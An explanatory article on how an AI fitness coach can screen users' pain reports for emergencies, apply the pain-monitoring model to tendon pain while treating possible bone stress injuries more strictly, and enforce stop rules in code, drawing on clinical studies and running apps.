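A coach shouldn't wait for muscle pain, weakness and red or brown urine to appear together before suspecting exertional rhabdomyolysis. *Exertional Rhabdomyolysis Among U.S. Active Component Service Members, 2021–2025* (2026) notes that over half of patients don't have all three. WHEC therefore tells military clinicians to test anyone who has either severe muscle pain or cola-coloured urine after recent exercise. The test measures creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle. WHEC diagnoses the condition at 5,000 units per litre, while other experts prefer 10,000 to avoid labelling healthy athletes as ill. A coach doesn't have this test result, so it can raise the possibility of rhabdomyolysis but can't rule it out.

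The condition is rare even in the military. In 2025 it affected about 40 in every 100,000 US service members, though the rate among recruits was 219 in every 100,000. Nearly half of all cases were hospitalised. The rate among civilians using an app could be much lower. But WHEC's list of contributing factors includes exercise that doesn't match a person's fitness, excessive motivation and inexperienced trainers, and a keen beginner with a badly designed programme could have all three.

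### Why single back-pain signs are weak

*Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* summarises a review of 16 back pain guidelines, which together list 46 warning signs of cancer, fracture, infection or cauda equina syndrome. Some are very common, such as being over 50 or having had pain for more than a month. A coach that referred every user with any of these signs would refer most older people with back pain.

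A sign's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who show the sign, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition who don't show it. Raison, Alwan and colleagues (2014), in *The Reliability of Red Flags in Spinal Cord Compression*, measured both in 206 patients an emergency department had admitted with acute back pain. Scans showed compression of the spinal cord or the cauda equina in 32 of them. Bladder or bowel trouble had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 73%. Numbness in the saddle area, the part of the body that would touch a saddle, had a sensitivity of only 27% and a specificity of 87%.

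In that hospital, bladder or bowel trouble would raise the chance of compression from 16% to about 31%. But *Let's Be Honest* puts cauda equina syndrome at fewer than 1 in 2,000 people who seek care for severe low back pain. If the sign worked equally well in that group, its presence would raise the chance to only about 1 in 800, and its absence would halve it. The sign may raise the chance further in app users, because they are less likely than hospital patients to have bladder trouble for some other reason, such as strong painkillers.

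A coach should ask both "Are you having trouble passing urine?" and "Have you had any accidents?", but the first is the better question. *Bladder ultrasonography in the assessment of cauda equina syndrome* cites research in which urinary retention, the inability to empty the bladder, had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. At those values, the chance that a user has the syndrome would rise from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 23 if they had retention. The same review describes eight patients with confirmed compression, of whom seven had retention and only three were incontinent.

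The coach also shouldn't wait for all the classic symptoms of cauda equina syndrome. *Avoiding Misdiagnosis in Patients with Neurological Emergencies* describes a series of 32 patients in which fewer than 20% had the classic combination of pain down both legs, leg weakness, saddle numbness and loss of bladder or bowel control. Specialists find the diagnosis hard too. *Characteristics and clinical features of cauda equina syndrome* reports that scans confirm only 14% to 48% of suspected cases. If a user has back pain with new urinary retention or saddle numbness, the coach should stop asking questions and treat it as an emergency, because the damage can be permanent. Being over 50 is not enough reason to do this. *Diagnosis Value of Patient Evaluation Components Applicable in Primary Care Settings* gives estimates that being over 55 raises the odds of the syndrome by anywhere from 1.5 times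 to 8 times, which is too wide a range to build a rule on.

### The Ottawa ankle rules without a clinician

Emergency departments have a much better tool for twisted ankles. The Ottawa ankle rules tell clinicians which patients need an X-ray. In the version in NHS Scotland's *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, someone with pain around the ankle bones needs one if any of these is true:

- pressing on the bone hurts at the tip of the outer ankle bone or along the lowest 6 cm of its back edge
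- pressing on the bone hurts in the same places on the inner side
- the person could not take four steps right after the injury and still can't in the emergency department

A related rule for the midfoot adds two places to press, the navicular (a bone on the inner side of the arch) and the base of the fifth metatarsal (a bump about halfway along the outer edge of the foot).

The Ottawa ankle rules detect most fractures but also flag most people who don't have one. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 studies of 8,560 adults and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 25%. Suppose 1,000 people twist an ankle and 140 of them have a fracture. At those rates, following the rules would mean X-raying 772 people and missing 13 fractures. Earlier reviews put the sensitivity for adults at 97% to 99%, which would mean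 missing one to four fractures. The studies varied so much that the true figure is uncertain.

All those results come from trained examiners. In *Can patients apply the Ottawa ankle rules to themselves?*, Blackham, Claridge and Benger (2008) gave 50 emergency patients an illustrated questionnaire and asked them to examine their own ankles before a clinician did. All 50 concluded that they needed an X-ray. The clinicians applied the rules and agreed for 45 of them, but only seven patients had a confirmed fracture. One of the other five had a ruptured Achilles tendon, so a patient can have a serious injury even when the rules correctly indicate that no X-ray is needed.

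The patients agreed with the clinicians fairly well about most of the tender spots, even though pressing on the right piece of bone takes some knowledge of anatomy and a firm thumb. They agreed least about walking, giving different answers in 33 of 50 cases, which is worse than chance. The rule asks about two different times in one question, so some people may have answered about one and some about the other. A coach should ask only, "Can you take four steps now, even with a limp?"

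Users, then, can't clear themselves alone. They may find a tender bone by pressing, but nobody has shown that they can reliably rule one out. The pictures probably helped as well, and wording can easily go wrong without them. *Knowledge-Based Expert System for Orthopedic Injury Management* describes software that turns the rules into instructions for patients. These include pressing around the midfoot and "near the base of your toes", but the bump on the fifth metatarsal is well behind the toes.

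Asking whether a user can walk is useful, but it isn't enough to rule out a fracture. De Carvalho, Marcolino and Daleffe (2025), in *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, reviewed the records of 144 patients aged 16 or under, 29 of whom had fractures. The full rules caught all 29, with a specificity of 55%. Being unable to walk four steps caught 83%, with a specificity of 77%, so about one in six patients with a fracture could still walk. A coach can send a user who can't walk for assessment, but being able to walk doesn't mean it's safe to run.

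### Who needs a lower threshold

Some users need help even when their symptoms are milder. For people with heart disease, the coach should treat unusual breathlessness, palpitations or near-fainting as a reason to stop exercising, without waiting for chest pain. Family history also matters. NICE recommends an urgent heart assessment for anyone who has blacked out and has heart failure, new breathlessness or a relative who died suddenly of a heart problem before the age of 40.

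In adolescents, an injury near a joint may involve the growth plate, the softer zone where a bone lengthens. Clinicians disagree about using the ankle rules for this group. NHS Scotland excludes anyone under 18, while GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, applies the rules from the age of 3. Heart symptoms during exertion also matter more in adolescents. *Cardiac warning symptoms in paediatric out-of-hospital ventricular fibrillation cardiac arrest survivors* found that half of the arrests happened during exercise, compared with about a tenth in studies of mostly adults. It counts a seizure during exertion as a possible sign of a heart problem, though a parent or coach would probably think of epilepsy.

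Older people's bones break more easily. The Ottawa knee rule, as given by GPnotebook, calls for an X-ray of any injured knee in a person aged 55 or over, whatever else the examination shows. Osteoporosis, which thins the bones, is a reason to suspect a fracture even sooner, at any age. A small stumble can break a hip or wrist, and sudden back pain after lifting a weight may be a collapsed vertebra. Long-term steroid tablets weaken bone in the same way, so the coach should ask about those too.

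Pregnancy and recent surgery both make blood clots more likely. A swollen calf might be a strain in another user, but users in these groups need a same-day assessment, especially if only one leg is swollen. A pregnant user should stop the session at once if they have vaginal bleeding, leaking fluid or regular contractions. After an operation, the surgeon's restrictions override the exercise plan, and fever or a hot, weeping wound suggests infection. *Avoiding Misdiagnosis in Patients with Neurological Emergencies* also lists a recent spinal procedure and blood-thinning drugs as warning signs in back pain.

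How much to lower the threshold is a matter of judgement. A simple approach is to move these users up one step. If an answer would lead to an easier session for a healthy 30-year-old, the same answer would lead to a medical assessment for someone who is pregnant or has osteoporosis. The coach needs to know which users are at higher risk before anything hurts, which is a good reason to ask about health at sign-up and again from time to time.

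### Putting the questions in order

The coach should first ask about whatever could do the most harm if it waited. It can then find out what the user can still do, and leave the history of the pain until last:

1. **"Have you had chest pain, fainting, trouble breathing or confusion, or hit your head?"** A yes ends the questions. The coach stops all exercise and directs the user to urgent or emergency help.
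2. **A question about the emergencies that affect the painful part.** For an injured limb, the coach asks about a crack, a changed shape, numbness, cold or blue skin and tight, rapidly worsening pain. For very sore muscles, it asks about dark urine, swelling and weakness, for a back about numbness between the legs and trouble passing urine, and for a painful calf about swelling on one side. A yes ends the questions here too.
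3. **"Can you use it normally? For a leg, can you take four steps?"** If the user can't, she needs someone to examine the injury, and the coach can stop asking. If she can walk but limps, the coach rules out running and carries on.
4. **"When and how did it start, and can you point to it with one finger?"** The answer rarely settles the matter alone, but a sudden start or a tender spot on a bone points towards injury.
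5. **"Is it getting better or worse from one session to the next, and does it hurt at night?"** Improvement within a few days fits soreness. Worsening pain calls for an examination.

The coach should skip questions the user has already answered, but it shouldn't treat an unanswered question as a no. If a user ignores the question about chest pain and asks again about her knee, the coach still doesn't know whether she has chest pain. No trial has tested this sequence as a whole, although most of its parts come from the guidance above.

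The questions don't lead to a diagnosis, and remote diagnosis is unreliable even with video and a trained examiner. *Agreement and concurrent validity between telehealth and in-person diagnosis of musculoskeletal conditions* includes a small study of 28 painful shoulders, in which final-year physiotherapy students examined people both remotely and in person. The specific diagnoses from the two examinations were the same in only 19% of cases and similar in 41%. The examinations agreed on the broad type of problem in 79% of cases, and a coach needs only that broader answer.

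### Three messages

On Monday a man writes to an AI coach, "Quads are wrecked from Saturday's squats. Leg day again?" He has no chest pain, faintness or other general symptoms. His urine is its normal colour, his thighs aren't swollen, and he can bend his knees fully and climb stairs, though it hurts. The ache is dull, affects both thighs and began on Sunday morning. This is delayed soreness near its peak, and he can keep exercising if he adjusts the session to how he feels. If he had said that he couldn't bend his knees and that his urine looked like cola, the coach would have stopped asking questions and sent him for an urgent blood test.

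The woman in the third week of her running plan has a sore shin. She answers no to the emergency questions and can walk without a limp. But the pain began ten days ago, which is too long for soreness, and it is directly on the bone, in a spot she can cover with one fingertip. It now starts after five minutes of running, down from fifteen last week, and her shin ached in bed last night. She doesn't need an ambulance, but she needs to stop running until someone has examined the leg, because these answers together fit a bone stress injury. If the pain had covered a hand's length of her inner shin and eased from week to week, it would have suggested something milder.

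A third user asks, "Banged my knee on yesterday's hill run. Went blank near the top and came round on the ground. Ice or heat?" She seems to have fainted during exertion and may have hit her head as she fell, but a chatbot tuned to answer the question might well advise her only about the knee. The exchange therefore ends at the first question. The coach should tell her not to exercise and to get medical help today, or to call an ambulance if she has chest pain, is short of breath, feels confused or faints again. It should also tell her to mention the blackout before the knee, so that the clinician checks her heart.

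## When exercise can continue despite pain

The man with sore thighs can keep training because his soreness will fade within days, but other pain lasts much longer. *Efficacy of heel lifts for mid-portion Achilles tendinopathy (the LIFT trial)* (Bourke, Munteanu and colleagues, 2024) cites recovery times of 21 to 479 days for Achilles tendinopathy. A runner who waited for all the pain to go could lose more than a year of training. Waiting would also delay the standard treatment, exercise that loads the tendon and often hurts. Physiotherapists therefore need a rule for how much pain is acceptable, and many use the pain-monitoring model. An AI coach can apply this model too, because it requires only a few numbers from the user, but it can be dangerous to follow when the pain comes from a bone.

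### The pain-monitoring model

The user scores her pain from 0 to 10 during exercise, straight afterwards and again the next morning. She can carry on with the activity as long as three conditions hold:

- Pain during and straight after exercise is no higher than 5.
- By the next morning it has returned to its usual level.
- Pain and stiffness do not increase from week to week.

*Training load and pain response during progressive resistance training* used a version of the model with a more finely divided scale for people with hip arthritis. It treated 0 to 2 as safe, 3 to 5 as acceptable and anything above 5 as high risk. If a participant's hip still hurt more than usual the day after a session, the researchers reduced the load at the next one.

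Each condition detects a different problem. A score above 5 shows that today's session is too hard while there is still time to ease off. The morning check detects delayed pain, since a tendon can feel fine once it has warmed up and then hurt the next day. The weekly comparison detects slow changes. Someone who scores 3, then 4, then 5 on successive Mondays never exceeds the limit, but her tendon is probably tolerating the exercise less well each week. A coach that asks only for a pain score out of ten checks only the first condition.

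A coach can easily misjudge a user's "usual level" of pain, so it has to record a baseline before it can apply the rule. Someone who has had a sore tendon for months may wake with pain of 2 every day, so a 2 on the morning after a run is no reason to cut back. The same score would be a warning in someone who normally wakes without pain.

### Thomeé's study and Silbernagel's trial

The pain-monitoring model began as part of a treatment for knee pain. Thomeé (1997), in *A comprehensive treatment approach for patellofemoral pain syndrome in young women*, treated 40 patients aged 15 to 28 who had pain around the kneecap. They were split into two groups, which both received education, pain monitoring and gradually harder training, and differed only in the type of muscle contraction they trained with. After a year, 85% of the patients were taking part in sport without pain. Because both groups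 monitored their pain, the study can't show whether the monitoring helped, and Thomeé listed spontaneous recovery among the possible explanations for the improvement.

Ten years later, Silbernagel, Thomee and colleagues (2007) tested the rule itself in *Continued sports activity, using a pain-monitoring model, during rehabilitation*. They randomly assigned 38 people with Achilles tendinopathy to two groups of 19 and gave everyone the same programme of increasingly heavy calf exercises. One group could keep running and jumping within the pain limits, while the other had to stop those activities for the first six weeks. Both groups started with an average score of 57 on a questionnaire that measured pain and function from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning no symptoms. After a year, the group allowed to keep running averaged 85 and the group told to stop averaged 91. The rates of improvement did not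 differ significantly.

Bourke and colleagues slightly overstate this trial's findings when they cite it as evidence that the approach is safe and gives results comparable to complete rest from aggravating activities. With 19 people in each group, the true difference after a year could plausibly range from 13 points in favour of the six-week break to 1 point in favour of continuing to run. *Pain-guided activity modification during treatment for patellar tendinopathy* (Sprague, Couppé and colleagues, 2021) gives 13 points as the smallest difference that matters to patients on the equivalent questionnaire for the tendon below the kneecap. The comparison group also didn't rest the tendon completely, because they loaded it with calf exercises throughout. Silbernagel and colleagues concluded more cautiously that they could demonstrate no negative effects.

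The trial shows that people can keep running on a sore Achilles tendon, within limits and alongside proper treatment, and still improve a great deal. That matters to someone who would otherwise give up. Sprague and colleagues point out that stopping a sport can leave the tendon less able to tolerate the sport's loads when the person returns, while carrying on as normal may not give it enough time to recover.

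Their own study tested the model on pain in the tendon below the kneecap. Nine people were allowed to stay active within the pain limits for six weeks, and six had to avoid running, jumping and anything else that hurt. The first group completed 86% of their treatment and the second 67%. Better adherence would be a strong argument for the model, but with 15 people the gap could easily be due to chance.

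### Painful against pain-free exercise

*Should exercises be painful in the management of chronic musculoskeletal pain?* (Smith, Hendrick and colleagues, 2017) reviewed seven randomised trials of people with pain in the back, shoulder, Achilles tendon or heel that had typically lasted more than three months. In each trial, one group did exercises that were allowed or even supposed to hurt, and the other did pain-free exercises.

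Six of the trials, with 385 people, had usable figures for the first three months. The groups whose exercises could hurt had slightly less pain than the other groups (0.28 standard deviations). In the back pain trial, a difference of that size would be about two-thirds of a point on a scale of 0 to 10, which many patients would not notice. After a year or more, the difference was practically zero.

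The evidence is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Smith and colleagues rated the main short-term result as low quality. The "moderate quality" in their conclusion comes from a second analysis, limited to three trials with 215 people, which gave almost the same result. They found a larger benefit, of 0.59, between three months and a year, but it came from three small trials. When they left out the two with weaker data, the remaining trial showed no significant difference.

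A more basic problem is that the painful exercises were usually also heavier. In the heel pain trial, for example, one group did single-leg calf raises wearing a loaded rucksack while the other stretched the soles of their feet. If the first group did better, the reason may be the extra load rather than the pain. None of the trials recorded how much pain people felt during the exercises, so the review could not separate the effects of pain from those of load. I would read the review as evidence that an exercise can be useful even if it hurts, but not that exercise should hurt.

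In a Swedish trial included in the review, 97 people were waiting for shoulder surgery. Of those who did specific shoulder exercises at up to 5 out of 10 for pain, 24% later chose to have the operation, compared with 63% of those who did pain-free exercises for the neck and arm. Avoiding surgery is a bigger benefit than the review's average of two-thirds of a point, though here too the exercises themselves were different.

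A later paper, *Musculoskeletal pain and exercise* (Smith, Hendrick and colleagues, 2018), suggests that painful exercise might help because people can learn from it that a painful movement isn't necessarily harming them, and so become less afraid of moving. The paper describes the supporting data as preliminary and assumes that a clinician is there to explain the pain. An app that allows exercise at a pain rating of 5 but doesn't explain the pain isn't offering the same treatment.

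More recent trials are too small to be conclusive. Cavaggion, Luque-Suarez and colleagues (2024), in *Exercise into pain in chronic rotator cuff-related shoulder pain*, randomly assigned 43 people to exercise with or without pain. *Pain-Free Versus Pain-Threshold Rehabilitation Following Acute Hamstring Strain Injury* (2020) made a similar comparison in 43 men with a recent hamstring strain. A trial would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Smith and colleagues found.

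No one has established that 5 is the right pain limit, so a developer could choose 4 instead without contradicting any trial. *Autoregulation in Resistance Training for Lower Limb Tendinopathy* (Burton, 2021) describes one early tendon programme that had patients exercise without pain and another that had them push through it. In shoulder studies, limits of 3 and 4 were both more common than 5, according to *Painful considerations in exercise-management for rotator cuff related shoulder pain*, and some researchers set no number and left it to the patient's tolerance. The time allowed for pain to ease also varies. *Pragmatic Home-Based Exercise after Total Hip Arthroplasty* lets patients reach 5, but the pain should decrease within 30 minutes.

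### From a pain score to a smaller session

A pain limit is of little use to a coach unless it leads to a specific change in the plan. Hasani, Haines and colleagues (2020) give a clear example in *Efficacy of different load intensity and time-under-tension calf loading protocols*, the protocol for LOADIT, a trial of calf exercises for Achilles tendinopathy. Participants can keep running or playing sport with a pain score of up to 5, and pain may increase afterwards if it settles within about 24 hours.

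That second condition is hard to check in people who load the tendon every day, because the effects of one session overlap with those of the next. So the protocol adds a weekly test. The participant hops on one leg, does single-leg calf raises, and scores the pain in each. If the worse score is above 5, he reduces his most intense running or jumping activity by 20% to 50%, depending on symptoms. Once the score is below 5, he gradually increases the activity again.

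For example, a runner whose physiotherapist has diagnosed Achilles tendinopathy might do two easy 5 km runs a week and ten fast 400 m repeats on Saturdays. He usually wakes with a pain score of 1, and he does the hop and calf-raise test on Mondays.

| Week | Worst pain in Monday's test | Fast repeats on Saturday | Pain during repeats | Pain on Sunday morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
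| 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

In the first week his test score is below the limit, so the coach leaves the plan alone. His pain during the repeats is 5, which is acceptable, but on Sunday he wakes with pain at 3 instead of his usual 1. On Monday he scores 7 on the test. The coach cuts the repeats by 40%, from ten to six, and leaves the easy runs as they are. His running for the week, not counting warm-ups, drops from 14 km to 12.4 km, about 11%.

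The smaller session goes well, and his pain is back to normal the next morning. The following Monday he scores exactly 5. Under the protocol, the coach reduces the session above 5 and increases it below 5, so he does six repeats again. On the fourth Monday he scores 3, and the coach adds one repeat. A coach that had looked only at the score during exercise would have had him do all ten repeats again in the second week, because a 5 was within the limit.

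Hasani and colleagues let the professional choose a figure between 20% and 50%. Software needs an exact rule, such as 20% for a score of 6, 40% for a 7 and 50% for anything higher. These figures are only an illustration, and a developer would have to test them.

Strength exercises need their own sequence of adjustments. In LOADIT, if calf raises cause pain of 5 or more, the participant first reduces the weight. If they still hurt with little or no weight, he does them on flat ground, where the heel can't drop below the toes. If that is also too painful, he does five 45-second static holds instead until he can manage the moving version. A coach could likewise make an exercise easier for a sore shoulder or knee before removing it. The protocol for *Intermittent blood flow restriction with low-load resistance training for older adults*, which concerns knee arthritis, reduces the load much sooner,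 lowering it by 20% as soon as pain passes the equivalent of 2 out of 10.

Staying below the limit also doesn't mean the problem is getting better. *Pain and Function in the Runner a Ten (din) uous Link* (Francis, Thornley and colleagues, 2020) describes a fast club-level runner who trained for about two years with a sore Achilles tendon. His pain was mostly at 5 or below, he ran about 30 miles a week, and he set personal bests at three distances. When the pain flared up, he dropped a day's running, but he never did a structured programme to strengthen the tendon. He then began to lengthen one weekly run, and sometimes run it harder, to prepare for a marathon. His daily pain rose to 7, an injection didn't help, and nine weeks after the change he had to stop running.

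The runner took five weeks off running and started a 12-week programme of progressively heavier calf exercises, with shockwave therapy in the first weeks. His average pain fell from 6.6 in the first week to 2.2 in the sixteenth, when he was running 26 miles a week. This is only one case, and it is impossible to tell which treatment worked. Still, a coach that sees pain scores of 4 and 5 month after month should suggest treatment, even though those scores are within the rule.

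### What the pain score leaves out

The participants in these trials had a diagnosis. LOADIT admitted only men with Achilles pain that had lasted at least 12 weeks, was in the right part of the tendon, and came with matching changes on an ultrasound scan. Hasani and colleagues excluded anyone who had ruptured the tendon or had diabetes, inflammatory arthritis or certain nerve disorders. They also excluded anyone who had taken fluoroquinolones, antibiotics that can damage tendons, in the past two years. A physiotherapist then supervised each participant by video every week. Bourke and colleagues use similar criteria and ask participants to contact the research team if they develop a new pain.

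An AI coach usually has only the user's report, for example that her heel hurts and she rates the pain a 4. The coach can and should ask about the conditions on those lists, but it can't examine or scan the tendon. The evidence for the model therefore applies much more to a user with a diagnosis than to one without.

People also score pain differently. One person's 3 may be another's 6, and Smith and colleagues (2018) explain that long-lasting pain can make the nervous system more sensitive, so that the same pressure hurts more. An exercise can also hurt more with each repetition without any new injury. The coach should therefore compare a user's scores with her own earlier ones, not with the average user's.

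Even then, small differences in pain scores mean little. Sprague and colleagues put the smallest change that matters to patients at 1.7 points, so a 5 one Monday and a 6 the next may be much the same pain, even though the limit falls between them. The morning score and the trend over several weeks are more informative than one score near the limit. Painkillers distort all of these scores. LOADIT participants may take paracetamol, but the researchers record how often they use it. A coach should also ask about painkillers before accepting a low score.

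### Bone stress injury

Using the model on an injured bone is more serious than any of these problems. A bone stress injury develops when microscopic damage from running builds up faster than the bone can repair it. Doctors use scans to grade these injuries from 1 to 4. Grades 1 to 3 are stress reactions, and at grade 4 a fracture line is visible. A stress reaction can become a fracture if the runner keeps running.

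The model is unsafe because the early pain can be mild. Last week, for example, the woman with the sore shin began to feel pain after fifteen minutes of running. She might well have scored it 3 and woken the next day without it. She would then have been under the limit of 5 and passed the morning check, so a coach using the model would have let her run. The weekly comparison would have caught the problem only now, after several more runs on a weakening bone.

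George, Sheerin and Reid (2024), in *Criteria and Guidelines for Returning to Running*, reviewed 50 publications on bone stress injuries, focusing on the tibia, the larger bone of the shin and the most common site in athletes. They take any pain at the injured site as a sign of overload. The usual advice in the publications is to stop, rest until the pain has gone and resume at a lower level. A runner recovering from a bone stress injury should therefore not continue even at a pain level of 1, although a runner with tendinopathy may continue at 5.

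How dangerous the injury is depends on its location. Most stress injuries of the tibia are towards the back of its inner side, where they generally heal without major complications. Those in the front of the bone are high-risk because they can progress to a complete fracture or fail to heal, and may require surgery or a long period without putting weight on the leg. Sports doctors also treat injuries to the neck of the thigh bone, near the hip, as high-risk, along with those to the navicular and the base of the fifth metatarsal in the foot. An injury to the neck of the thigh bone often causes only a vague ache in the groin, which a user could easily report as a tight hip.

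Two questions are especially useful. The first is whether the user has had a stress fracture before, because George and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in risk among women who have, and a sevenfold increase among men. The second is whether she is eating enough. When people eat too little for the training they do, the body cuts back on other functions, including hormone production and bone maintenance. In research on elite distance runners, 37% of the women had stopped having periods and 40% of the men had low testosterone. These runners had 4.5 times the rate of bone injuries of those with normal periods or testosterone.

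A coach with access to nutrition and menstrual-cycle data, such as Google's, may already have some of this information. A runner with a sore shin, missed periods and a daily calorie target set by the app needs a medical assessment, and the coach should suspend the target until she has had one. It also shouldn't assume that only thin women get these injuries, because men get them too and people of any weight can eat too little for their training.

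### Returning to running after a bone stress injury

The evidence on when to start running again is thin. Of the 50 publications that George and colleagues reviewed, 39 were reviews or clinical commentaries and only two were randomised trials. Every publication that set criteria required the runner to be free of pain in walking and daily life first, for a period ranging from 2 to 28 days. Some also required a pain-free walk, ranging from one mile to 45 minutes.

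Sources disagree about whether the bone must stop being tender to the touch before someone returns to exercise. Many commentaries say it must, but a randomised trial and a large case series found that people who started with some tenderness still completed their return. George and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring tenderness in low-risk injuries and requiring that it be gone in high-risk ones. For injuries to the front of the tibia, they also want a scan to confirm healing. An ordinary X-ray often misses early injuries, so a clear result at that stage is no reassurance.

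Clinicians may add a hop on the injured leg and a test of strength. George and colleagues cite a 2016 consensus statement on return to sport, which recommends tests that imitate the sport's demands. They also stress that the runner should address the cause of the injury, such as a sudden increase in training or too little food. Both the Female Athlete Triad Coalition and the International Olympic Committee have published tools for judging the risk from under-eating. For decisions about returning to sport, George and colleagues prefer the coalition's, because researchers have shown that its categories predict bone injuries. Women in its high-risk category had 3.8 times the risk of those in the lowest.

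Once a clinician has cleared the runner, an AI coach could manage the schedule quite well. A cautious first session has two runs of 30 to 60 seconds with walking in between. She trains on alternate days, repeats each level several times and then lengthens the running intervals by a minute or two. The rest days are there because bone stops responding to repeated loading after a while, and regains 98% of its sensitivity after 24 hours of rest.

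She should build up distance before speed. In one study, peak stress in the tibia was 14% higher at a pace of about 4:46 per kilometre than at 6:40. A plan that speeds up whenever she beats her targets could harm her, so the coach needs to turn off those increases until she is back to her normal distance. The coach should not use the 10 percent rule in place of watching for symptoms, since George and colleagues found no research validating it for this purpose.

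### When the coach cannot tell tendon from bone

Some answers make a tendon problem more likely than a bone problem, or the reverse. The tendon signs below follow the LOADIT entry criteria and the case that Francis and colleagues describe. The bone signs combine the review by George and colleagues with standard clinical teaching.

| | Suggests tendon | Suggests bone |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Along a tendon, such as 2 to 6 cm above the heel | On a bone, often in a spot that one fingertip covers |
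| During a run | Often eases as the runner warms up | Builds up, and starts earlier from one run to the next |
| At rest | Stiff and sore for the first steps of the morning | May ache in bed or while sitting |
| History | Similar pain before in the same tendon | Earlier stress fracture, missed periods, under-eating |

These signs are not reliable enough for a diagnosis. Pain at the back of the heel could come from the tendon or the bone it attaches to, and a sudden increase in running can injure either. The coach should not ask a user to hop as a home test when the pain may be in a bone. The weekly hop in LOADIT is for people whose tendon a professional has already examined.

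If any of the bone signs is present, the safer choice is to stop running and jumping until someone has examined the painful area. The earlier calculation supports this. If a stress fracture would keep her from running for 12 weeks and the wait for an appointment is one week, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that continuing to run would cause a fracture is more than about 8%. She can usually cycle, swim or train her upper body in the meantime if it doesn't hurt. For pain in the groin, the front of the shin or the top of the foot, the coach should pause all exercise on her feet and press for an earlier appointment.

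The remaining users have no diagnosis and no signs of bone injury, such as a man with a mild ache along his Achilles tendon that is stiff in the morning and eases as he runs. Sending all of them to a clinic before their next run would be excessive. A reasonable compromise is to let them continue only if their pain stays in the safe band, at 2 or below, and is no worse the next morning, with no increase in distance or speed. If the ache persists after two weeks, they should have it examined. The pain limit and the two-week limit are both judgements that no trial directly supports.

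If a clinician then diagnoses tendinopathy, the coach can record the diagnosis and raise the limit to 5, but only for that tendon. If the man later reports a sore shin, the coach has to start again with the questions about bone.

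## How the software registers pain, stops a session and changes the plan

The rules about pain only help if the software receives the pain report, acts on it and still has it the next day. The woman with the sore shin, for example, should stop running until someone has examined her leg. An AI coach therefore has to turn "My shin hurts" into a record that the rest of the software can use, block her runs, and keep them blocked when the next morning's reminder is due.

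### How a pain report arrives

Free text provides the most information, because a user can say in one message where it hurts, when it started and what she was doing. But the software has to turn that message into data before it can change the training plan, so it either searches for certain words or has a language model fill in fields such as body part, start date and pain score. A search for "faint" would miss a runner who "went blank near the top" of a hill and wrongly flag a user with "a faint ache". A language model should handle both messages better, though it may fill in a detail the user never gave. Free text also only works if the user mentions the pain, and many people won't mention a twinge.

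Buttons give a clear signal but little detail. A Runna user who taps "Not Feeling 100%" can give a reason, such as illness, aches and pains or a busy schedule, according to Tom's Guide's *I’m deep into marathon training, fighting the flu*. She can then lower the difficulty, keep only easy and long runs, do only short easy runs, or stop running. The adjustment lasts at least three days and, according to Runna's *Feeling Unwell?*, at most 14. She also chooses a slow, balanced or quick return to full training.

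The runner makes all of these decisions herself. Runna recommends the slow return after illness and the quick one for people who were just busy, but neither account mentions the app asking where it hurts or limiting what someone with an ache can choose. A woman with a bone stress injury could keep her long runs. If she stopped running instead, she would have to add another adjustment after two weeks, or the plan would start to build up again. Runners also can't use the button for days that have already passed, so the Tom's Guide reporter could not log that week's two missed runs as illness.

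Some apps collect more detail about an injury. RunMotion Coach's *How to pause your training plan* describes a form on which paying users mark the injured area and can leave the end date open, which is sensible because few people know when an injury will heal. They can then choose a break, less intensity, no change or more intensity. In its general advice on injuries, RunMotion Coach accepts moderate pain if it settles overnight and doesn't build up over the weeks, which are two of the pain-monitoring model's conditions. But the form has no field for a pain score, so the software can't check either condition.

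Software can also infer a problem from what the user does. In *How should I use TrainAsONE when returning from an injury?*, Radford (2026) tells users of the running app to stop if a ten-minute run becomes uncomfortable after five minutes. He expects the system to detect the unfinished session and "almost certainly" make the plan easier. But an unfinished run is weak evidence of pain, because the runner may have stopped for rain or a phone call. The software also can't detect pain this way if the runner finishes the session despite it.

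### Reading pain from a face

SherpaAI, a research prototype from Plaksha University in India, is designed to detect pain without asking the user (Agarwal, Ghoshal and colleagues, *SherpaAI*, 2026). One camera points at the user's body and another at her face, and a classifier labels her expression as low, medium or high pain. A microphone picks up changes in her voice that suggest fatigue, and a wristband measures her heart rate. A language model receives all of this, along with the repetition count and any error in form, and gives advice of at most 15 words through a headset.

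The pain classifier was right 79.3% of the time on a standard set of test images. In Agarwal and colleagues' own test setting, it matched users' pain ratings 76% of the time. They do not report how many of the errors were people in severe pain whom it labelled low, which is the error that matters most. Since the users' ratings served as the correct answers, a coach that asked users to rate their pain would have done better. A camera is more useful for someone who can't easily answer in the middle of a set.

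Research cited in the same paper links wrinkled noses and dropped jaws to hard effort, but people in pain wrinkle their noses too. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that SherpaAI cannot reliably distinguish harmful strain from useful exertion and call this a significant barrier to real-world use. A workout camera also can't record pain that comes later, such as the ache the woman with the sore shin felt in bed.

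A coach can reduce most of these gaps by asking "Did anything hurt?" after every session. The user answers with a tap, and a yes opens the longer questions. If she doesn't answer, the software should record the answer as unknown.

### Stop rules outside the language model

SherpaAI's safety depends on instructions to its language model. The prompt tells the model to act as a cautious, certified fitness professional, to prefer rest or lower intensity when there are signs of strain, and to avoid medical advice. Three certified trainers rated 30 of its messages an average of 4.72 out of 5 for safety. But the prototype has no separate filter to catch the occasional message that breaks these instructions, and Agarwal and colleagues accept that a finished product would need one.

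A stop rule written in ordinary code is more dependable than relying on the model. If the user reports chest pain, the program ends the session and blocks the next ones, whatever text the model produces. The model can explain the decision but has no command to reverse it. Such a rule is also faster. SherpaAI's spoken advice took 1.4 seconds on average and more than two seconds in the slowest cases, whereas a stop button can end the exercise at once.

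Consumer apps already have simple ways to adjust a plan for an injury. Radford advises injured runners to set a maximum duration in TrainAsONE, perhaps only five or ten minutes, and to switch off speedwork. If hill sprints keep aggravating an injury, support staff can disable them for that user.

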